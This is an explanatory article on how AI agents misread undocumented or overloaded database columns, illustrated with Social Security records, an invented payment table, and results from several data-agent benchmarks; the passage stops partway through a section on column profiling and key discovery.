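# How AI agents infer the intended meaning of overloaded and undocumented data schemas

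## What a schema leaves unsaid

A database schema declares a database's tables, their columns, the type of data each column accepts, and the keys that connect tables. Software needs the schema to store and retrieve values, but anyone who wants to use those values also needs to know what they mean. Two columns of the same type can hold different kinds of information, and the meaning of a single column can vary from row to row.

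The people who queried a company's database used to know much of this extra information, or knew whom to ask. Some of their work is now done by AI agents, which are language models that use tools in steps to run queries, read files and sometimes change records. An agent working with an unfamiliar database has to infer what the columns mean from whatever evidence it can find. If it infers wrongly, the database usually raises no error and returns a number that often looks reasonable.

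### Tables, keys, codes and types

A table is a grid in which each row represents one thing or event of a given kind, such as an employee, and each column holds one type of fact about it, such as a hiring date. A primary key is a column, or a combination of columns, whose value identifies exactly one row. For example, employee number 004217 belongs to only one person. A foreign key is a column whose values refer to the key of another table, so the department number in an employee's row identifies a row in the departments table. Joining two tables means matching their rows on shared values like these.

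Many columns hold codes, and a data dictionary lists what each code means. The US Social Security Administration has one for a file of earnings records that it released to researchers. In the SEX column, 1 means male, 2 means female and 3 means an unspecified gender code. Without the dictionary, a reader could guess the meanings of 1 and 2, but might swap them, and would have little basis for guessing what 3 means.

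Even a good dictionary can mislead someone who does not know its history. *The 2006 Earnings Public-Use Microdata File* (Compson 2011) reports that when the agency built this file, it removed 5,935 people whose recorded birth year was before 1870. The dictionary's lower limit for birth year therefore reflects this cleaning and is a poor guide to the source records.

A column's declared type reveals even less about what its values mean. If the type is INTEGER, the database will accept whole numbers, reject "abc", and add, compare and sort the column's values. But 1500 may be a price in dollars or cents, a branch office, a number of days or a code for "refused", and the database will total branch codes just as it totals prices. William Kent's *Limitations of Record Based Information Models* (1979) gives the example of 123456789, which might identify a person or a machine. Nothing in the data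 shows which, and Kent observed that the description of the record almost never does either.

### Overloaded and undocumented fields

An undocumented field is a column whose meaning appears in no description the agent can reach, though it may be recorded in a binder or remembered by a retired programmer. An overloaded field is a column whose values mean different things in different rows, periods or programs. A column that is both is hard to interpret because the agent must discover that there are several meanings before it can look for any of them.

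Overloading is often the least bad choice open to a designer. In one of Kent's examples, a company assigns cars to employees, who have six-digit numbers, or to departments, which have four-character codes. The designer might create one column for the employee, one for the department, and a third to show which applies. But then a clerk could fill in both identifiers, and every new kind of assignee would require a new column. Separate tables for each kind of assignee avoid this, but anyone looking up who has car 97 must know how many such tables there are and search them all. The designer can instead declare one text column wide enough for any identifier. This keeps the table simple, but in Kent's words, "Only users (and the code in their programs) know which is which."

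With that last design, the database can no longer check the format of the value or follow it to the right employee or department. Kent also noticed that if two kinds of thing can share an identifier, as when a vehicle's registration number happens to equal a tool's inventory number, even the format of the value can't show which one is meant.

### How meaning depends on context

*Data and Reality* (Kent, 1978) compares data structures to maps, which show highways in red although the highways themselves are not red. Kent confined himself to humdrum material such as personnel files, bank records and inventories, and thought that even there people had ample room to misunderstand what the information meant. He also wondered whether record keeping had lost something it needed when people no longer had to ask an office clerk where to find a thing and how to read it.

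In the 1990s Cheng Hian Goh, Stuart Madnick and Michael Siegel, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for connecting databases called context interchange. Every source of data carries assumptions that its users share and so never write down, and every receiver has assumptions too. In their method, someone writes out both sets of assumptions, called contexts, separately from the data. A program called a mediator then compares the contexts and, where they differ, converts the values.

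The standard example is an unstated unit. One source lists each company's revenue in a local currency, with yen in thousands, while the receiver expects unscaled US dollars. A yen revenue listed as 1,000,000 is a billion yen, so an analyst who compares it directly with a dollar figure gets the currency wrong and is also off by a factor of a thousand. Context interchange handles this well if somebody can supply the contexts, but an agent with an undocumented schema has to reconstruct them first.

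Besides units, context often supplies a discriminator, which is a column or date whose value determines how to read another column. Suppose the company with the cars keeps a column for the type of assignee beside its all-purpose text column, with E for employee and D for department. The type column is the discriminator. If someone copies the assignee into a report without the type, readers may not be able to tell whether it is an employee or a department.

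A column's meaning can also depend on the date, when a rule changes but the column keeps its name. Compson gives an example from the earnings records. Suppose a person earns $25,000 in wages and $25,000 from self-employment in a year when Social Security taxes earnings only up to $40,000. Before 1994, the agency's record would include only $15,000 of the self-employment income, the part that fit under the ceiling. From 1994 onward, it would include the full $25,000, because the government had removed the cap on earnings subject to the Medicare tax. An economist who plotted self-employment income across 1994 without knowing this would see a jump that didn't reflect a real rise in income.

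A sentinel value is an ordinary-looking value that stands for a special state. The usual example is 9999-12-31 in a column of end dates. When a contract has no end date but the column can't be empty, the designer uses a date so remote that it sorts after all the others. Read literally, that date means the contract lasts about eight thousand years, and a few such rows will make the average contract length useless.

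Databases mark an absent value as NULL, and a value can be absent because the fact does not exist, nobody knows it, nobody asked, or the question does not apply. In a personnel table, an empty termination date normally means that the person still works there. An empty middle name may mean that the person has none, or that a clerk skipped the field.

The grain of a table is what one row stands for, such as one order, one order line or one day's total. Someone who takes the number of rows in a table of order lines as the number of orders will overcount. Grain can also change within a single dataset. Social Security's electronic summary of earnings has only one total per person for 1937 to 1950, because early computers had little storage and converting the paper and microfilm records would have cost too much. From 1951 it has a figure for each year. A program that treated the early total as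 one year's pay would greatly overstate a person's annual earnings.

### How records get this way

Kent remarked that adding fields to records generally takes a major effort, and this leads to a good deal of overloading. Staff who need to store a new fact look for a column that nobody uses any more. For example, a FAX column that has been idle for years might begin to hold a customer's loyalty tier. Everyone in the office knows about the change, but the column is still named FAX in the schema.

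COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, has overloading built in. Its REDEFINES clause lets a programmer give the same storage several layouts, so that the same eight characters hold a date in one type of record and an amount in another. The program tests another field to decide which layout applies. When a company later copies such a file into a relational database, that storage may well become a single column, while the layouts stay in the source code, from which an agent may be able to recover them.

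Vendors of business software cannot foresee what each customer will want to record. Oracle's business applications therefore include spare columns with names such as ATTRIBUTE1, and each customer decides what to store in them. Oracle calls this a flexfield. A customer can also give the same column different meanings in different contexts, using another column to indicate which meaning applies. Two companies with the same product and schema may therefore store entirely different facts in ATTRIBUTE1, so knowing what the column means in one installation does not help interpret it in the other.

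A migration can also leave a column with values stored in two different ways. For example, a programmer might start storing new amounts in cents instead of dollars but not backfill the column, that is, rewrite the old rows to match. The change is small and easy to make, and it causes no problems until someone adds up amounts from both before and after it.

Schemas can also lose declarations they once had. Nagarajan and Altman (2026), whose paper *DBAutoDoc* describes a system that writes documentation for such databases, mention administrators who dropped primary keys to speed up bulk loading and foreign keys to speed up inserts. The remaining columns have names like trn_amt_3 and flg_b. Nagarajan and Altman call production systems with no declared keys, comments, dictionary or diagram "dark databases". They estimate that documenting a database of several hundred tables manually costs $12,000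 to $48,000, which helps to explain why so many owners never commission it. They say dark databases are common, based on experience with their firm's clients, but acknowledge that no large study has counted them.

Kent argued that descriptions are missing because people maintain catalogs, the files in which a database keeps its own descriptions, mainly for the system, and the system needs very little information. In the installations he described, the catalog often covered only the key fields. The other fields were described inside the application programs, with no assurance that the programs' descriptions agreed.

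### Very old people in the Social Security records

On 11 February 2025 Elon Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, told reporters that a cursory examination of Social Security data had turned up people who were 150 years old. Five days later he posted a chart of the number of people in each age bracket "with the death field set to FALSE" (Nitzberg 2025, Fox News). The chart showed more than 20 million people aged 100 or older. On 18 February Trump said that "maybe millions" of them were drawing benefits.

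*Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), a public report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, had already examined the Numident, the agency's file of everyone to whom it has issued a Social Security number. It found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death information. About 44,000 of them, roughly one in 430, were receiving payments, and some of those 44,000 were no doubt alive. About 18.4 million were receiving no payments and had no reported earnings in the past 50 years. The auditors thought most of the 18.9 million had probably died decades earlier, before electronic death reporting.

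The chart made a missing value easy to misread. An empty date of death in the Numident means that nobody entered a death on that record. The chart's FALSE probably came from an empty date, which would mean someone had turned "no death on file" into "not dead". In *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025), the Social Security Administration said only that these people had no date of death on their records and might not be receiving benefits.

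The table's grain, or what each row represents, caused as much confusion as the blank. The numbers appeared to come from the Numident, which covers every Social Security number ever issued. The New York Times (2025) pointed out that this is a far larger population than the people who now receive cheques. Sherman and Czopek (2025), in *Elon Musk’s chart doesn’t prove millions of centenarians fraudulently get Social Security*, added up the chart's brackets and got more than 398 million people, which exceeds the country's population of about 341 million. They also noted that Musk never specified which database he had used. One person can also have several records. About 1.7 million of the people in the audit had more than one number, and the agency had entered the death on one of their records and left the other blank. One of them was a man born in 1901, whose death the agency recorded in 1988.

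Auditors with full access to the file had also made a mistake with it. In 2015 the same office counted 6.5 million people aged 112 or older with no recorded death. It disclosed in a footnote to its 2023 report that the earlier data were incomplete because they inadvertently included only records with an entry coded L or D, the codes for life and death claims filed before March 1972. The missing deaths were still a real problem. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers that belonged to people aged 100 or older.

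Many of Musk's critics claimed, on little evidence, that COBOL fills in a missing date as 20 May 1875, the day governments signed the Metre Convention in Paris, so that anyone with an unknown birthday would turn 150 in 2025. The main support came from *Are 150-year-old Americans receiving Social Security checks, as Elon Musk said?*, in which Jacobson (2025) credited the idea to social media commenters and reported that experts found it plausible. In *COBOL, Dates, May 20, 1875, and Disinformation*, a post plainly hostile to those critics, the programmer Chaney traced the story to a social media post whose author, in a follow-up, wrote "I assume" of the key step. Chaney is right that COBOL as these systems used it has no date type and hence no default date, and that programmers store dates however they like.

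This does not fully rule out the theory, since a programmer at the agency could have chosen 1875 as a filler. If so, a large number of people should appear at age 149 or 150, and they do not. FactCheck.org, in *Trump, Musk Exaggerate Scale of Improper Social Security Payments to the Dead*, calculated from Musk's chart that only about 6.5% of the people aged 100 or older were between 150 and 159, compared with 17% between 140 and 149. It added that nobody without access to the database could verify the cause.

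The best evidence had been in print since 2011. Compson and colleagues at the agency graphed the birth years in a 1% sample of Social Security numbers and found an abnormal spike at 1900. It contained 24,843 people, and Compson attributes it to a coding error. The Numident had no birth year for 3,464 of them, so 1900 apparently meant "unknown" in the earnings file. Another 13,405 people in the sample had a blank birth year. The critics had guessed at a kind of fault that does occur in these records, but they had the wrong year and were looking at the wrong column. Most of the very old people on the chart probably had genuine birth dates but no recorded death.

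The meaning of a death entry has also become less certain since then. Kornfield, Rein and Natanson (2025) reported in *The Washington Post* that the agency had added more than 10 million people to its deaths database since early March 2025. According to one former official, it assumed they were dead without clear evidence. KSL NewsRadio's *What we know about the Social Security Administration listing thousands of living immigrants as dead* reports that in April the agency moved the names of roughly 6,300 living immigrants into the same database, which the White House had begun calling the "Ineligible Master File". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported Trump administration pushes Social Security Administration to misclassify immigrants as dead* includes a later reply in which the agency stated that it had changed the records in early June so that this group no longer appeared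 as deceased. An entry in a May 2025 copy of the file may therefore mark a reported death, a presumed one, or an administrative decision about someone who is alive.

### PAYHIST, an invented example

Outsiders cannot open the Social Security files to settle such questions, so this section uses PAYHIST, an invented payment history of 10,000 rows, with one payment per row, that is small enough to check by hand. In the table below, an agent would see the names and types in the first two columns. The last column gives each field's true meaning, which is not documented anywhere.

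| Column | Declared type | What the values mean |
|---|---|---|
| POST_DT | DATE | Posting date of the payment |
| AMT | INTEGER | Whole dollars in the 3,000 rows from before 2012; cents in the 7,000 later rows |
| TRN_CD | CHAR(1) | C in 6,000 rows, B in 4,000 rows; the discriminator for REF |
| REF | INTEGER | A cheque number where TRN_CD is C; a branch code where TRN_CD is B |
| END_DT | DATE | Closing date; 9999-12-31 in the 2,300 rows that are still open |
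| STAT | INTEGER | Status code; 7 means "disputed" |

A query that joins REF to a list of branches without filtering for rows where TRN_CD is B will attribute cheque number 412 to branch 412. A query for the latest closing date will return 31 December 9999. An agent can see that the value 7 occurs in STAT but has no list to look it up in, so it could reasonably guess "failed", "reversed" or "closed".

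AMT does the most damage. The stored numbers add up to 450,000 in the rows from before 2012 and to 94,500,000 in the later ones. The earlier figure is already in dollars and the later one needs dividing by 100, so the true total is

$450,000 + $945,000 = $1,395,000.

Suppose that an agent decides that AMT is in cents, which is correct for seven rows in ten, and runs this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(AMT) / 100.0 FROM PAYHIST;
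```

The result is 94,950,000 divided by 100, or $949,500, which is $445,500 (about 32%) too low. The query is valid and the column is numeric as declared, so the database returns no error. The average payment is $94.95 instead of $139.50, and someone unfamiliar with the data would find either figure plausible.

The opposite mistake would be easier to catch. An agent that treated every amount as dollars would report a total of $94,950,000, about 68 times the correct figure, and anyone who knew the business would probably question it. But an agent that looks at a handful of recent rows before writing the query will see only amounts in cents.

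## The mistakes agents make with records

AI agents tested on larger databases have made many errors like the misread amounts in PAYHIST. The table below groups these errors into six kinds of misreading, with an everyday example of each and any sign it leaves in the results.

| Misreading | Example | Sign in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column among similar ones | Adding up a running balance instead of the individual payments | A total that is too large, or no sign at all |
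| Identifier joined to a different kind of identifier | Matching cheque number 412 to branch 412 | No matches, or scattered matches with no pattern |
| Wrong grain | Counting order lines as orders | More rows than distinct order numbers; totals that grow after a join |
| Current value used for a past date | Applying a customer's present tier to last year's orders | Errors that cluster around the dates when something changed |
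| Missing filter or faulty join | Including cancelled orders, or losing customers who have no orders | Rows of an unexpected kind, or a total slightly off |
| Right method, wrong quantity | Counting the messages a system kept when the question is how many it sent | Usually none until someone compares another source |

### Real cases of misreading

A motor-racing database in BIRD, a widely used set of test questions about databases, has two tables with a column named "points". In the results table the column holds the points a driver won in one race, and in the driver standings it holds a running total. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, report that their model used the running total to find the driver with the most points, while the reference answer used the points per race.

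Some invented figures show how much this can matter:

| | Race 1 | Race 2 | Race 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A, points per race | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Driver A, running total | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Driver B, points per race | 0 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Driver B, running total | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |

Driver B won more points, but an agent that adds up the running totals will name driver A, because it counts the 25 points from the first race three times. The columns have the same name and hold the same sort of number, so the agent has to look at how the values change from race to race to tell them apart.

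*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a similar problem with joins on a column that appears in two tables but holds account numbers in one and service identifiers in the other. If the two sets of numbers don't overlap, the join returns no rows, so the agent can see that something is wrong. If they do overlap, some rows match by chance and the result looks normal. Ahmed's experiment used only 21 questions on synthetic data, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often such errors occur.

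A query with the wrong grain can still return the right answer. In one of Zhu and Choi's examples, a model asked to average a customer's order totals averaged the prices of the order lines instead. The two averages were equal because each of that customer's orders happened to have a single line. If another customer had one order with lines of $10 and $20 and a second order with a single line of $30, the same query would return $20, the average line price, instead of $30, the average order total.

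Missing filters were the most common real defect that Zhu and Choi found in their best model. For instance, a table of California schools also has rows that are not schools, and the school name is empty in those rows. When asked for the codes of schools with more than 500 pupils, the model didn't filter out rows without a name, so its results included rows that were not schools. An inner join, the usual kind, silently drops any row that has no match in the other table, and in another of their cases this removed valid records.

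### Ambiguity in the question and in the data

Zhu and Choi examined 64 answers that their model still got wrong after training. They attributed 44 to ambiguous questions and 20 to the model. One question asked for "Fresno schools", but Fresno is both a city and a county. The database has a clearly named column for each, so only the person asking can say which they meant. Another question concerned "single-bonded molecules", which could mean molecules with at least one single bond or molecules with only single bonds.

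One way to tell the two sorts of ambiguity apart is to ask whether a perfect explanation of what the user wants would settle which query to write. If it would, the ambiguity was in the question, but if the agent would still not know which column to use, at least some of the ambiguity is in the data. Zhu and Choi count the racing example as an ambiguous question, but by this test the ambiguity is partly in the data, because a user can ask for "all the points each driver won, race by race" and the agent must still find out which of the two columns holds them.

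The same goes for a case they count as the model's fault. A transactions table has a Price column that holds the price of one unit. To find the average price per item, the model divided the sum of Price by the sum of the quantities, as though each price covered the whole transaction. The question was clear enough, and asking the user to rephrase it would not have helped.

### Argo-Bench

Most tests compare an agent's answer with one that a person worked out from the same records, which the person may also have misread. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) avoids this problem by simulating a company and keeping the simulator's own account of what happened. The company handles 81 million restaurant delivery orders in New York City in 2024. Its prices, pay and volumes follow the city's published statistics and real delivery firms' filings.

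The team at TextQL exported this world to 235 tables with about 7.5 billion rows. The tables follow the layout of Oracle E-Business Suite, software that large companies use for accounts, orders and payroll, with 76 custom tables for things like courier shifts and promotions. The export leaves out some facts, such as which couriers stole orders. An agent has to reconstruct these from the tables, while the grading program reads them directly from the simulator.

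In each of the 210 tasks, an agent explores the tables with queries and Python programs, then takes an action, such as banning accounts, filing a forecast, allocating a budget or publishing the figures behind a dashboard. Where possible, the grader scores the consequences of the action. For example, when an agent bans customers, the grader adds credit for the fraud prevented and subtracts credit for the honest business lost. A task counts as solved at 95 points out of 100. The team also wrote a solution to every task using only the exported tables, so the tables contain the evidence an agent needs.

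They tested 14 models available in September 2026. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks. Seven of the models, each at its highest setting for reasoning effort, scored as follows:

| Model | Solved (%) | Mean score | Forecasting | Dashboards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8 | 59.5 | 35.3 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6 | 51.8 | 34.6 | 54.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 51.8 | 39.5 | 71.0 |
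| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8 | 49.5 | 38.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.6 | 36.8 | 27.9 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.3 | 28.4 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 17.3 | 2.5 | 21.5 |

The best agent's 34.8% doesn't only measure how well it understands its records, because about a third of the tasks ask for forecasts, and a forecast can miss even when the agent has read every column correctly. The dashboard tasks are a closer measure because they mostly involve rebuilding past figures. Opus averages 84.6 on them, but other models and lower effort settings did much worse. Across all runs, 66.9% of the dashboard tables that had the required structure scored zero because of wrong values, although a single wrong cell is enough for a zero.

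Argo-Bench is easier than real work in one respect. Tomitsuka and colleagues left out old tables that overlap with current ones and figures that disagree between tables, because if an old table contradicted an active one, the right answer would depend on undocumented conventions. The three consultants who helped design the schema called this omission the biggest difference from their customers' systems. It keeps the grading fair, but it also means that agents never face two conflicting records with no evidence of which one the company trusts. Oracle also publishes the meaning of its standard tables, so a model may know many of them from training.

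### The membership task

One dashboard task shows how an agent can use a past record wrongly. A company sent customers push notifications in April and May 2024, some with a discount and some without. The dashboard must compare the results separately for members of the company's subscription program and for everyone else, so the agent has to decide whether each customer was a member when the message went out. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran the task with 47 combinations of model and effort setting, and three published the right table.

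The company records membership in two places, the contract and the billing history. A contract has a start date, an end date and, after a cancellation, a termination date. The billing history lists events, such as renewals and declined charges, with their times. When a charge fails, the customer keeps the benefits for seven days. If no later attempt succeeds, the company cancels the contract about three weeks after the failure, and only then enters the termination date.

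If a charge fails on 1 April, the customer's benefits stop after about 8 April, but the contract runs until about 22 April. A customer who receives a message on 15 April is by then no longer a member, although the contract is still running.

Twenty-four runs determined membership from the contract dates. Half of them treated each contract as ending on its termination date and counted 7,664 too many messages in the members' column, against a correct total of 861,125. The other half ignored termination dates and counted 36,824 too many. The smaller error was less than 1% overall, but some rows of the dashboard contain only a few hundred messages. It made one row's message count wrong by 27% and changed the sign of one of the 31 comparisons between a discount and a plain reminder.

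GPT-6.1 Sol started with the same mistake. It defined a member as anyone with a running contract and recorded that definition in a note. Then it checked the definition against a separate table of orders on which the company had applied a member benefit. Among the 198,230 orders of 1 April, it found 1,057 from supposed members who had received no benefit.

Claude Opus 5.5 then switched to the billing history and ended each membership at the declined charge. Its earlier rule had included customers who received no benefit, but the new rule excluded customers on 903 orders that did have a benefit. The model sorted the orders by the number of days since the customer's last declined charge and saw that every order in the first seven days had a benefit and none did from the eighth day on. It added this seven-day grace period to the rule, which left seven mismatches.

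All three successful runs, including GPT-6 Astra's, checked their definition of a member against this second source. Tomitsuka and colleagues describe this check as a general difference between runs that passed and runs that failed, but checking did not guarantee success. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its second-highest effort setting, found 1,363 orders that contradicted its rule. It tried ending benefits at the declined charge, which 976 orders contradicted, and keeping them until cancellation, which 1,247 contradicted. It chose to keep them until cancellation, even though more orders contradicted that rule.

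Opus made a different error at the same effort setting. It confirmed that 99.9% of the orders with a member benefit fell inside its membership periods, but it didn't look for orders inside those periods that had no benefit. It needed that second check to catch people wrongly counted as members, because a rule that treated every customer as a member would have scored 100% on the first.

### Counting the wrong thing

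Another task asks how many location reports the couriers' phones sent each month. The app sends a report at each step of a job and every half hour while a courier is waiting for work. The data warehouse keeps all the job reports but only one report an hour from each waiting courier. An agent that counts the stored rows will therefore undercount the reports sent, even if its arithmetic is correct.

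Of 47 completed runs, 46 got all 12 months wrong, although the grader allowed an error of 1%. Twenty-nine gave 13,575,751 reports for January, the number stored. The true figure was 14,541,453. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap in the timing, wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, and submitted the count anyway. Opus tried to reconstruct the missing reports from shifts and order assignments and overshot by 48.7%. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its highest setting, added back the missing half-hourly reports. It estimated their number from gaps in the sequence of report identifiers and checked the estimate against a second count.

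Agents can make the same kind of mistake with dates. One dashboard measures how long the company withholds money from restaurants, multiplying each amount by the number of days it is held. GPT-6 Astra correctly counted the days until the payment date. Opus counted until the payment cleared the bank, and its total was 7.3% higher. Both models had the same year-end balance to the cent, so comparing those balances would not have revealed the mistake.

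In a fraud task, an agent misread the absence of a mark, as happened with the Social Security death dates. The agent had to find couriers who stole orders, and the prompt suggested learning from couriers the company's risk system had flagged earlier. GPT-6 Astra assumed that flagged couriers with no deactivation or confirmed theft were honest, and trained several statistical models on that assumption. But of the 456 flagged couriers who had never been deactivated, 254 were thieves the system had failed to catch. Astra found none of the 78 couriers it was supposed to find. Given a shorter prompt without the suggestion, the same model examined the delivery evidence and found 40.

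### The Data Agent Benchmark

The Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) uses records that were deliberately damaged to make them hard to interpret. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first asked six companies what made questions hard for their data agents. They then took public datasets, split each across at least two database systems, and introduced the problems the companies had described.

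In a set of book reviews, for example, the book's identifier is called book_id in one table and purchase_id in the other, and the values have different prefixes. The team also deleted the publication date column and moved the dates into a free-text description. An agent has to recognise that the two identifiers refer to the same books and extract the dates from the description. Nearly three-quarters of the questions involve mismatched identifiers of this kind, and 62% need specialist knowledge, such as which share price to use after a stock split.

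The first version of *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, released in March 2026, had 54 questions, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 38% correctly on a single try. A later edition has 104 questions on 17 datasets. GPT-5.5 leads with 57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 48%. Since the questions changed along with the models, the rise from 38% to 57% is a poor measure of progress. The scoring is also somewhat generous, because a response that contains the correct answer counts as correct even if it also contains wrong information.

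Ma and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 57% to faulty execution of a sound plan, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to the wrong choice of data. Execution errors include a search for "MALE" that also matches "FEMALE", and a search for a publication year that matches part of a book's catalogue number. A human reviewer checked 30 of the failures and agreed exactly with GPT-5's label on 20. A different model split the failures almost evenly between wrong plans and faulty execution but also attributed few to the wrong choice of data, so the finding that such errors are uncommon is more reliable than the exact percentages.

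This seems to conflict with Argo-Bench, where many runs failed by reading the wrong record or measuring the wrong quantity. Some of the difference comes from size, since 15 of DAB's 17 datasets have six tables or fewer, which leaves an agent few wrong tables to choose. The two papers also categorize errors differently. One DAB agent averaged each book's average rating when it should have averaged the individual ratings. Ma and colleagues call this a wrong plan, but it is also a mistake about grain.

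Some evidence suggests that agents don't readily revise their ideas. *Evals for Data Agents*, hamel.dev's summary of a talk by Shankar, reports that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it. Agents did much the same in several of the failed membership runs.

### High scores on older benchmarks

Scores on the older benchmarks alone make the problem look nearly solved. On 24 September 2026, the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a set of 547 database questions, was 96.7%, up from 23.8% when the benchmark was released. The best score on BIRD was 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for people. Zhu and Choi's model reached the human level, scoring 93.8%, on a version of BIRD that experts had corrected.

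These results show that models have become very good at writing queries, but they are much weaker evidence that a model can work out what unfamiliar records mean. About 70% of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions use public datasets from Google's BigQuery service, and Tomitsuka and colleagues point out that tutorials and textbooks describe such schemas. Four-fifths of the tables have the same columns as some other table, often because the owner stores each day's data separately. Roughly seven in ten questions need at most two distinct tables.

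BIRD goes further and supplies part of the interpretation, in notes on how each question's words correspond to the stored values. For example, one note defines a "sodium-free" recipe as one where the sodium column equals 0. An agent with an undocumented schema would have to find that out. Both benchmarks also have many errors in their answer keys, which makes small differences between scores hard to interpret.

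Another weakness is the usual test, execution accuracy, which passes a query if it returns the same result as the reference query. The averaging mistake would pass if every order had only one line. While training one model, Zhu and Choi used a program that searches for data on which two queries give different results. It found such data for about a third of the queries that had matched the reference answer.

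### What stronger models have fixed

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. On Argo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 17.3 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 51.8. GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly 13 points higher than GPT-6 Sol. More reasoning also helps. The three models that solved the membership task did so only at their highest reasoning setting. Training can also make models less likely to disregard definitions. One of Zhu and Choi's models counted recipes with sodium below 5 as sodium-free, even though a note defined the term as 0. Such errors made up 8 of 33 failures before Zhu and Choi changed the training and 1 of 23 afterwards.

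Much of what stronger models now recover is in the data but not in the schema. For example, gaps in the identifiers show that half the waiting couriers' reports are missing, which no column name indicates. Models can also infer the purpose of a payment. Asked to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses, GPT-6 Astra made the cuts where bonuses bought the fewest hours of work, and its plan lost money. The company paid the bonuses mainly to avoid a more expensive kind of pay at busy times. Opus inferred this from the records and scored 99. A fuller prompt, which stated the purpose and mentioned that the company had randomly withheld some bonuses, raised the average score across all settings from 18.5 to 61.7.

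In another task, the prompt didn't make clear what the user meant. The user asked how many orders the company had turned away because kitchens were full, and all 47 runs produced a wrong figure. Opus found the code that marks these refusals but instead used the reasons restaurants enter when they decline an order themselves. After the team added to the prompt that the platform, not the restaurant, refuses the order, 18 of the 47 runs passed. Tomitsuka and colleagues accept that the original wording was partly to blame, though the other 29 runs still failed after the change.

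Extra description does not always help this much. Ma and colleagues removed the schema descriptions from DAB, along with hints about how they had corrupted the data, and no model's score fell by more than five percentage points. On a set of government spending records, agents without the hints never noticed that the identifiers were corrupt. In another case, an agent abandoned a correct answer to one question because of a hint about a different question. The hints were mostly about damaged values, whereas the added sentence about full kitchens identified the event to count.

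None of these tests shows that a better model can supply a meaning nobody recorded. In PAYHIST, an agent can check how often status code 7 occurs and whether payments with that code stay open longer than others. The results may make "disputed" more likely than "closed", but "under review" could produce the same pattern.

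## Profiling the stored values

A profile is a statistical summary of the values in a column. An agent can compute one with ordinary queries, even if nobody has documented the table. It helps to do this before deciding what the column means, because an agent that has already labelled AMT as cents has little reason to check whether the older rows use the same unit.

### What each measurement can show

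| Measurement | What it can suggest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nulls | The fact applies only to some rows, or recording began late | Why a particular value is missing |
| Number of distinct values | The column is an identifier, a category or a constant | What it identifies, or what the categories are |
| Lengths and patterns | A date, postcode or other format, or a mixture of formats | Which of several things share the format |
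| Range | A rough scale, and impossible values | The unit |
| Frequent values | Codes, defaults and placeholders | Whether a common value is real |
| Checksum | A numbering scheme with a built-in check | Which scheme, if several use the same check |
| Change over time | The date when a unit, code or program changed | Whether the recording changed or the business did |

A profile of PAYHIST shows that TRN_CD has two distinct values, B and C, and REF has 6,032. TRN_CD is therefore probably a category, and REF looks more like an identifier. The counts don't show what B and C stand for or what REF identifies.

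Character patterns can help spot columns that mix different kinds of values. *FAHES* (Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues, 2018) replaces each capital letter with u, each small letter with l and each digit with d, then counts the repeats. "Male" becomes ul3, and a nine-digit American ZIP code becomes d5-d4. *Auto-Detect* (Huang and He, 2018) uses generalised patterns to find incompatible values within a column. It found tens of thousands of errors in Wikipedia tables and company spreadsheets, with precision above 98% in manual checks. But in an overloaded column, values that look incompatible can all be correct, so an agent that treats the rarer format as an error may delete good data.

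Profilers usually sample large tables, so they can miss rare meanings. If 1% of the rows contain a special code, a random sample of ten rows will miss it about 90% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include it. Taking the first few rows is riskier, since they often come from a single period or program.

Some identifiers contain their own test. Payment card numbers end in a check digit, which the issuer computes by a rule that Hans Peter Luhn devised at IBM. To check a number, start from the right, leave the last digit alone and double every second digit. If doubling produces two digits, add them together. For the number 4127031, this gives:

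| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Doubled | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Result | 4 | 2 | 2 | 14, so 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The results add up to 20, which is a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If a clerk swaps the 0 and the 3, the results for 4127301 add up to 17, and the number fails.

One in ten arbitrary numbers passes the Luhn check, so a single pass means very little. If 1,000 unrelated numbers in a column all pass, they almost certainly follow the scheme. They still may not be card numbers, because Canadian social insurance numbers and mobile phone serial numbers use the same rule, although their lengths differ. About 599 of the 5,990 six-digit values in REF should pass by chance. A result near that figure would mean only that REF has no Luhn check digit.

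### Keys and links between tables

Profiling several columns together can reveal the keys that a database no longer declares. It relies on three kinds of regularity, defined below.

A unique column combination is a set of columns whose combined values never repeat. For columns X, any two different rows t and u must satisfy t[X] ≠ u[X]. The combination is minimal if dropping any one column would create repeats, which makes it a candidate for the primary key.

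A functional dependency, written X → Y, holds if any two rows with the same value of X also have the same value of Y. If every row for branch 412 has the same city, and likewise for every other branch, then branch → city holds.

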